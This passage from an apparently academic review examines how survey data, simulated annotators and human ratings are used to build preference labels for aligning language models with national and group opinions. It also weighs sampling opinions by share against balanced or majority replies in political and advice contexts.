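Converse studied survey respondents, so non-attitudes also affect labels simulated from survey data. Suppose 30% of respondents have no view and pick one of four answers at random. Among the others, 70% hold the most common view and 10% hold each of the other three. The most common answer will then get 56.5% of responses, and each of the others will get 14.5%. A model that matched these shares exactly would be partly reproducing random answers.

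A "don't know" option lets people without a view say so. Ghafouri and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that adding one can dramatically change the distribution of answers, but they give no figure. Percentages from a question that forces a choice therefore aren't strictly comparable with percentages from a question that includes the option.

Question wording is a bigger problem for simulated labels than for the survey itself, because every rephrased question keeps the original's answer shares. In a small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, about 13% of participants gave inconsistent scores to prompts that differed only slightly in wording. Yao and colleagues' small talk differs from the survey's wording by much more than that. Question order can also affect answers, and a preference pair presents its question without the earlier questions from the interview.

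People may be more inclined to give answers that sound respectable, a tendency called social desirability, in front of an interviewer. Japan's World Values Survey answers came by web and post, so part of any apparent difference between Japan and countries that used interviewers may come from the method. The answer shares alone don't show how large that part is. Translation can also create false differences if a word means something slightly different in another language. Repeating the question wouldn't reveal this, because people may interpret it the same way each time.

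Some outdated survey questions are easy to spot, such as the one about keeping troops in Iraq. A developer can ask annotators about a current issue instead, but those labels will also become outdated.

### Replies that annotators never get to choose

Annotators can choose only among the replies they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, reports a study of 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts with four replies each. The researchers selected three of the four replies to cover both ends and the middle of a value dimension. The two main dimensions, which came from analyses of the World Values Survey, run from traditional to secular values and from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression.

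People's preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 language models. The models' English replies were almost all on the secular and self-expressive side and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

Preference datasets usually get their candidate replies by randomly sampling from models like these. Averaged over the models, a set of four replies included one expressing traditional values 15% of the time and one expressing survival values 30% of the time. If a set lacks the kind of reply people prefer, recruiting more annotators can't reveal that preference. When the researchers asked a single model to write four replies representing diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. Models trained on such sets learned all four value preferences better than models trained on replies sampled from 21 models.

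This may also explain part of Chen and Zheng's result. If the replies in PRISM hardly differ in the values they express, knowing a participant's values can't help much in predicting which reply they prefer.

Survey-built pairs avoid the problem because a researcher asks for a reply for every answer option, including those a model would rarely choose by itself. Opinions that the questionnaire leaves out will still be missing from the pairs. But this advantage comes from how the researcher obtains the replies, and annotators could label the same pairs. The Community Alignment study already combines the two approaches by taking its value dimensions from a survey and its preferences from people who read the replies.

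### Simulated annotators from census records

A developer can also invent individual annotators instead of recruiting them. For *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) started with US census microdata, which are records of individual people with details such as age and income. They added values and quirks from a hand-written list, personality scores based on published statistics, and further details from GPT-4. They also used GPT-4 to remove profiles that contradicted themselves, which left 1,586 personas.

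Castricato and colleagues made 317,200 preference pairs by having GPT-4 answer each prompt without seeing the persona, then rewrite the answer to suit the persona. The rewritten reply was always labeled as preferred. When GPT-4 played the personas, it agreed with 96% of the labels, but this is a weak test because GPT-4 had also written both replies. Since every rejected reply is generic, training on these pairs also rewards tailoring replies to a persona more directly than it rewards favoring one view over another.

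Castricato and colleagues then recruited 80 people to play 20 of the personas, with four people for each. GPT-4's agreement with them was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People and GPT-4 therefore make similar choices when given the same written profile. But the researchers didn't ask real people with the same age, income and personality as the personas, who might choose differently.

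PERSONA is an intermediate design, with real people's circumstances and largely invented opinions, whereas PLURAL uses real opinions too.

### Replacing a fifth of the simulated labels

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) seem to have run the most direct test so far of how much simulated labels harm a trained model, in *Who Should We Listen to More?*. Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), decides which simulated labels to replace when a developer can afford only some human ones. They used Roleplay, a dataset of fictional personas and pairs of replies, with a label for the reply each persona prefers. Its African collection, for example, supplied 77 personas, each with 612 comparisons.

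The experiment had four steps:

1. A small model, Qwen3-4B, reads a persona and two replies and estimates the probability $\hat p$ that the persona prefers the first. This is the simulated label.
2. Three other models make the same estimate. Write $\hat\mu$ for their average. The expected squared error of the simulated label is then
$$s = \hat\mu(1-\hat p)^2 + (1-\hat\mu)\hat p^2$$
3. WAPA repeatedly picks the comparison where the dataset's own label would add most to estimated welfare, until it has picked 20% of them. In the main setting, it gives extra weight to personas with poor simulated labels and to a randomly chosen tenth of the personas, which stands for a group the developer wants to prioritise.
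4. Qwen3-4B trains with DPO on the dataset's labels for those comparisons and on the simulated probabilities for the other 80%.

If Qwen3-4B gives the first reply a probability of 90% and the other models average 30%, the expected error is 0.57. If the other models also average 90%, it is 0.09. WAPA therefore mostly uses its budget where the other models' predictions contradict Qwen3-4B's or where the outcome is uncertain.

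Ding and colleagues compared the resulting model with one trained only on simulated labels and one trained only on the dataset's labels. WAPA closed 75% to 86% of the average gap between those two models in how well they predicted preferences, for both familiar and new personas. Choosing the comparisons on which Qwen3-4B was least certain closed only 40% to 49%.

The difference itself was small, probably only one or two percentage points. This estimate is based on BAL-PM, an earlier selection method, which recovered 50% to 59% of the difference and scored 0.30 to 0.52 percentage points below WAPA. That gap between the two methods is roughly a quarter of the whole difference.

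Both sets of labels in this comparison came from language models. A model made the dataset's labels for fictional personas, although Ding and colleagues call them "ground truth" and describe the method as acquiring human labels. To simulate asking a person, the researchers revealed the stored label. The experiment shows that a few well-chosen labels from a better source can correct many from a worse one, but it doesn't show how much either source's labels differ from those real people would give.

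People took part only in a small final check, in which 13 raters gave 128 rankings of replies by how well each suited a persona. The WAPA model had an average rank of 2.30, about the same as the model trained on all the dataset's labels (2.31) and better than the model trained on a random fifth of them (2.75). But the raters put the fully labelled model first 38% of the time and WAPA 27%. The personas were fictional, and the raters did not rank the model trained only on simulated labels.

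A second part of the work uses real survey data from 3,130 Americans who each answered the same 30 OpinionQA questions. It tests which answers to collect but does not train a model on them. Qwen3-4B's predictions of individual answers scored between 42% and 44%, on a scale where 100% means no error. Giving every option equal probability would have scored between 60% and 67%, depending on the number of options, because the measure penalizes confident mistakes. Even after WAPA replaced a fifth of the predictions with real answers, the average score was at most 60%. This is a good reason to use real survey answers when they exist instead of having a small model predict them.

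There seems to be no equivalent test of labels drawn from survey shares. PLURAL's human evaluators compared replies from finished models, which doesn't show whether they would have agreed with the training labels. A direct test would be to have people in one country label a set of survey-built pairs, and then train one model on their labels and another on labels from the survey. With a small budget, the best pairs to have annotated might be those for which reasonable labelling rules give different answers, such as "very good" against "very bad" in the climate question.

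### From ratings back to survey answers

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* makes the comparison in the other direction, training reward models on people's ratings and testing them against survey results. The method, SCPO, starts with a general reward model and trains a version for each country on ratings from PRISM participants there. It can drop pairs on which the general model already agrees with the participants, and it gives less weight to pairs on which they disagree most strongly. To test a model on GlobalOpinionQA, the researchers have it score each answer to a question and compare the scores with the share of the country's respondents who chose each answer.

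The table gives the accuracy of the general model and the best SCPO version on held-out PRISM preferences, then their similarity to the survey (one minus the JSD, as a percentage).

| Country | PRISM accuracy, general model | PRISM accuracy, SCPO | Survey similarity, general model | Survey similarity, SCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.5 | 61.1 | 83.0 | 92.6 |
| Australia | 59.6 | 60.3 | 82.1 | 81.8 |
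| Mexico | 51.6 | 67.7 | 84.0 | 92.5 |
| Canada | 60.4 | 66.1 | 82.9 | 91.9 |

The model got clearly better at predicting ratings in the same three countries where it moved closer to the survey. In Australia it did neither. This is some evidence that ratings of AI replies and answers to opinion surveys partly reflect the same views, even though the raters and survey respondents were different people.

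However, the survey test covers only four countries, and the selection favours the method. The researchers left out New Zealand and Israel because ordinary fine-tuning had done better there. They also left out South Africa, saying GlobalOpinionQA has no data for it, but Yao and colleagues used 162 South African questions from that dataset. The test also doesn't compare SCPO with ordinary fine-tuning on each country's ratings, so it can't show whether the improvement depends on SCPO's filtering and weighting.

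Part of the nine-point gain in Chile, Mexico and Canada could also come from less extreme scores, just as a higher temperature brought Jo's untrained model closer to OpinionQA. Rescaling the general model's scores before the comparison would show how much of the gain came from the ratings.

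## Holding an opinion and wanting an assistant to voice it

Training reward models on people's ratings brought the models closer to national survey answers in three of four countries, so people's opinions and their preferences about replies seem to be related. Building preference pairs from surveys relies on a much tighter connection. It assumes that a person who holds opinion X prefers a reply that voices X, and therefore that a model that voices X as often as the population holds it is aligned with that population. Agarwal and colleagues come close to stating the first assumption when they keep only beliefs about what people ought to do, reasoning that other beliefs don't specify what an AI should recommend.

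Suppose a woman tells an interviewer that her country should admit fewer immigrants, and later asks an assistant whether it should. She may want a reply that makes her case well, or she may want both sides because she is about to argue with her brother or suspects she has missed something. She may also think that a machine talking to millions of people shouldn't take sides, since it might take the other side with some of them. Her survey answer is consistent with all three wishes, because the interviewer asked about immigration policy and not about how an assistant should reply to her.

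Suppose 60% of a population wants less immigration and 40% doesn't. In each group, 70% would most like a reply that sets out both sides, and the rest would most like one that argues their own side. Across the population, 70% want both sides, 18% want a case for restriction and 12% want a case against it. A survey-built dataset usually has one reply per answer option, so its pairs compare only the two one-sided replies. Every label could be right, if people forced to choose between those two would pick their own side, but training would still never steer the model towards the two-sided reply that most people want.

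### What people approve of

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much people like different kinds of AI replies. They recruited 7,434 Americans and chose 20 divisive issues, including mass deportation and birthright citizenship. Each participant gave their own position on four issues and rated one AI reply on each. The 200 questions used as prompts were nearly all adapted from Reddit posts and ranged from neutral to hostile. Five models answered each prompt in their default manner. GPT-5.4 also wrote a reply for each side and a balanced reply that gave both sides equal space.

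The table shows average agreement with "I approve of this AI response", where 0 is strong disagreement and 1 is strong agreement.

| Reply | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
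| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The first step holds for the comparison that survey-built pairs need, between replies on a person's own side and replies on the opposing side. People rated replies on their own side 0.27 higher, a little more than one step on the five-point scale. But they rated the balanced reply only 0.06 below the reply that agreed with them.

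That loss varied a lot between issues, reaching 26% on abortion for conservatives and 14% on police funding for liberals. One participant who read a balanced reply about school vouchers objected, "There is no place for school vouchers, period." For someone like that, the survey answer predicts the preferred reply quite well.

The design leaves some doubt about the 0.06. Each participant rated only one reply per issue, so the averages don't show how many people would pick the balanced reply over one on their own side. Stray and colleagues also told GPT-5.4 to state one-sided arguments as facts, and a gentler reply that agreed with the reader might have scored higher. Finally, participants judged answers to questions other people had asked, and balance may appeal to them more there than in their own conversations.

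A larger study also found some demand for neutrality. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 Americans, who compared replies from 24 models head to head on 30 political topics. Instructing a model to be neutral made its replies seem less slanted, particularly to Republicans, and raised reported satisfaction.

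People choosing a chatbot behaved more like partisans. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), 88.8% of liberals chose a left-leaning bot, but only 64.2% of conservatives chose a right-leaning one. Because these bots checked facts, the choices may reflect which bot people trusted to be accurate as much as which opinions they wanted to hear.

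Smaller studies find both wishes in the same group of users. Some people interviewed for *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), a study of a voting advice chatbot, worried that it echoed their exact opinions. Some also praised its counterarguments for making them more open-minded.

Stray and colleagues propose a target for contested questions that uses approval instead of opinion shares. Write $s_1(y)$ and $s_2(y)$ for the two sides' average approval of reply $y$. First discard every reply that another reply could replace with a gain for one side and no loss for the other. Among the remaining replies $\mathcal{P}$, the target is the one with the most equal approval:

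$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} |s_1(y) - s_2(y)|$$

The balanced reply was the target on 12 of the 20 issues. The formula doesn't account for the size of each side, so it treats an issue that splits the public 90–10 like one that splits it 50–50. If labels were drawn in proportion to each side's share, the smaller side's reply would be preferred in only a tenth of the pairs on the 90–10 issue.

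### What developers say they aim for

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The February 2025 version includes the principles "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Together they suggest that a model should take no side by default but be able to present any side. Neither principle refers to how many people hold a view.

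Anthropic and Meta have also published work on political bias in their models. According to Stray and colleagues, both companies and OpenAI tune their models against their own neutrality tests. These tests all measure slant between US liberals and conservatives, and none uses human ratings. In July 2025, the White House also mandated ideologically neutral AI for government contractors. *AI's Political Architecture* points out that the government gave no guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias.

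A stated aim of neutrality doesn't guarantee equal approval from both sides. GPT-5.4's default replies scored 0.12 higher with the liberal side than with the conservative side, and Claude's scored 0.06 higher. Grok's scored almost equally with both, but on 19 of the 20 issues another tested reply would have pleased one side more without pleasing the other less.

A developer can avoid the first step by asking people about the assistant itself. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave. They largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they didn't. That sample is too small to show what each country wants, but a national survey could include the same kind of question. The share of people choosing each answer would be a much better basis for labels on contested topics than opinions about the topics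 themselves.

### One user and one sampled opinion

Even if everyone wanted a reply that voiced their own opinion, it wouldn't follow that a model should voice opinions in proportion to how many people hold them.

In the climate question, 8% of respondents called the EU's response "very bad". A model that matches the survey gives that verdict to about one user in twelve, at random. If users hold the same mix of views as respondents, the chance that a user gets their own answer is the sum of the squared shares:

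$$0.56^2 + 0.24^2 + 0.08^2 + 0.06^2 + 0.06^2 \approx 0.38$$

Always answering "somewhat good" would match 56% of users. If the aim is to give people the reply they prefer, sampling answers in proportion to their survey shares is worse than always giving the majority answer.

The approval scores give the same ranking. On a two-sided issue that splits 56–44, average approval would be about 0.61 for sampling by share, about 0.63 for always arguing the majority's side, and just under 0.69 for the balanced reply. Always arguing the majority's side would score higher than the balanced reply only if more than 78% of people were on that side. These figures assume that every issue matches the average of the 20, which abortion clearly doesn't.

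An assistant that voices opinions in proportion to how common they are matches the population only across many conversations. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* argues more generally that calibration to a population doesn't guarantee an appropriate reply for any particular user. Whether that matters depends on what the replies are for.

Sampling by share is right for simulating opinion. A pollster testing a draft questionnaire might sample a model a thousand times and should see the 8% view about 80 times. No single output matters, and the pollster knows that each one is a sample. Sampling by share also suits a teacher who wants thirty letters to a newspaper with a realistic mix of opinions. It is less useful for someone who wants to see the full range of arguments, because ten sampled drafts would miss an 8% view 43% of the time. That person needs one draft per position.

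Sampling by share is most doubtful for advice. The factory worker in PLURAL asks whether to join an unofficial strike. If a fifth of the country would join one, a proportional model would advise one such worker in five to strike. A worker who asked twice would get contradictory advice 32% of the time, even though nothing about the factory or the danger had changed. People who take advice from a friend with unusual opinions usually know the friend and can allow for those opinions, but a user of this model couldn't tell whether a view was common or rare unless the reply included that information.

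Varying the verdict between users has some merit even here, since an assistant that gave everyone the same one could narrow public opinion. But a developer can also avoid a uniform verdict by having the assistant present several positions to each user, so that nobody's advice depends on a random draw.

An assistant could also learn each user's opinion and voice it, which would fully satisfy the first step. In an interview with Fortune (2025), Cen, who worked on an MIT study of chatbots' answers about elections, advised developers against personalised political answers. She suggested starting with a fairly generic answer and letting the conversation shape what follows.

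Current models answer differently when advising someone from a country than when predicting that country's opinions. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 101 World Values Survey questions for 13 countries. In one condition, they told the model that the user was from a certain country. In another, they asked it how a person from that country would answer. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the answers to the country's survey distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. A negative number means the answers moved further away.

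| Model | User is from the country | Predict someone from the country |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.034 |

GPT-5.4 began at a distance of 0.343, so even a request for a prediction closed only about a fifth of the gap. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether closer alignment is always desirable. Their results for three of the models show that a model can predict a country's opinions more accurately than it reflects them in its answers to a user from there. A developer who wants better predictions can train a model for that task without changing its advice. DPO on PLURAL changes the advice because PLURAL's prompts are users' dilemmas.

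### Majority views that conflict with equality

The choice between predicting and advising matters most when a majority holds a view that conflicts with equality or safety norms. This can happen on gender egalitarianism, a topic on which PLURAL hardly changed the models. For example, 60% of a country's respondents might say that men should have priority when jobs are scarce.

One argument for representing this view faithfully is that the developer would otherwise decide which views to exclude. Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that language models disproportionately reflect Western values and can make the values in non-Western users' writing more uniform. A developer who matched the survey except where it offended their own norms would keep that bias on some of the questions where countries differ most.

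Stray and colleagues argue for including widely held views in a balanced reply. They say that an idea is no longer fringe once enough people hold it to create a recognisable controversy, and that suppressing it is then likely to be a mistake, even if it is dangerous. They warn that a faction excluded from democratic processes is likely to attack democracy.

Their suggested rule for including a view depends on how many people hold it, not on the strength of its arguments. If a reply has room for $k$ positions, any like-minded group that makes up at least $1/k$ of the population should be represented. A view held by 8% of the population would be guaranteed a place only in a reply with room for at least 13 positions.

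The case for limits starts from the objection that treating two sides equally preserves the status quo when one side oppresses the other. Stray and colleagues cite the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon for this objection. They answer that equal approval gives a small group more weight than its numbers would, that openly favouring one side drives the other to a different source of information, and that people often disagree about which side has the power. Stray and colleagues would still exclude some positions, such as imminent incitement to violence.

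Their first answer doesn't apply to survey-built labels, which never give the smaller side more than its share.

Their defence also covers a view presented next to its opposite, whereas a survey-built pair rewards a reply that argues for one view alone. Someone who asks what the country thinks about women and jobs can learn the 60% figure, and the arguments behind it, without harm to anyone. But if a manager asks whether to hire a man or an equally qualified woman, and the recommendation follows the majority view, the woman may lose the job because of it. She took no part in the conversation, and the survey result doesn't show that she was treated fairly. Faithful representation is therefore easier to defend in reports of public opinion than in advice that affects other people.

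*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends that researchers say whether they are estimating a human distribution or deliberately changing it. To follow this, a developer who sets limits could list the questions on which the model departs from the survey and still have the model report the true percentages when asked.

### What a survey-trained model may claim

Of the 70 works the same paper reviews, 29 specify both an objective and a human reference (the people whose judgments define success) clearly enough to classify. Three of them train on survey data in ways described earlier. The last column gives the claim their results support.

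| Work | Objective | Human reference | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Distributional | Country | On the survey's questions, the model states each opinion nearly as often as respondents did |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Steerable | Country | Training for a country brings the model's advice closer to that country's value profile |
| Suh and colleagues | Distributional | Subgroup | The model predicts US groups' answers to new questions better than prompting does |

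A claim about a country doesn't extend to the groups within it. The paper gives a hypothetical example with two equally large groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages matches the national 50–50 split but is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

A model that matches people's survey answers also hasn't necessarily learned their reasons for them. A model trained on survey-built pairs may reproduce the share of Brazilians who oppose unofficial strikes while explaining that opposition with reasons few Brazilians would give.

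The woman who wants both sides on immigration needs Overton pluralism, which calls for different evidence. Let $H$ be the set of views that people support or consider reasonable, and $M$ the set of views in the model's reply. The paper defines

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|H|}, \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M|}$$

A reply has low coverage if it leaves out a common view, and low validity if it includes views nobody holds. A survey could help establish $H$, since its answer shares show which of the listed views people hold, but they don't show which views people consider reasonable but don't hold themselves. The review found no eligible work that tests Overton pluralism for a particular country or subgroup.

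The paper also sets a minimum standard for reporting. Researchers should state how they sampled the population, where the judgments and candidate replies came from, how they obtained the model's answers and which metric tests the claim. GlobalOpinionQA has no column for the year, which makes the sampling difficult to report. For a model trained and tested on survey shares, a claim that met the standard might be that, when asked these questions in this format, the model gives each answer about as often as adults in this country did in this survey. This claim would not cover which replies those adults prefer.
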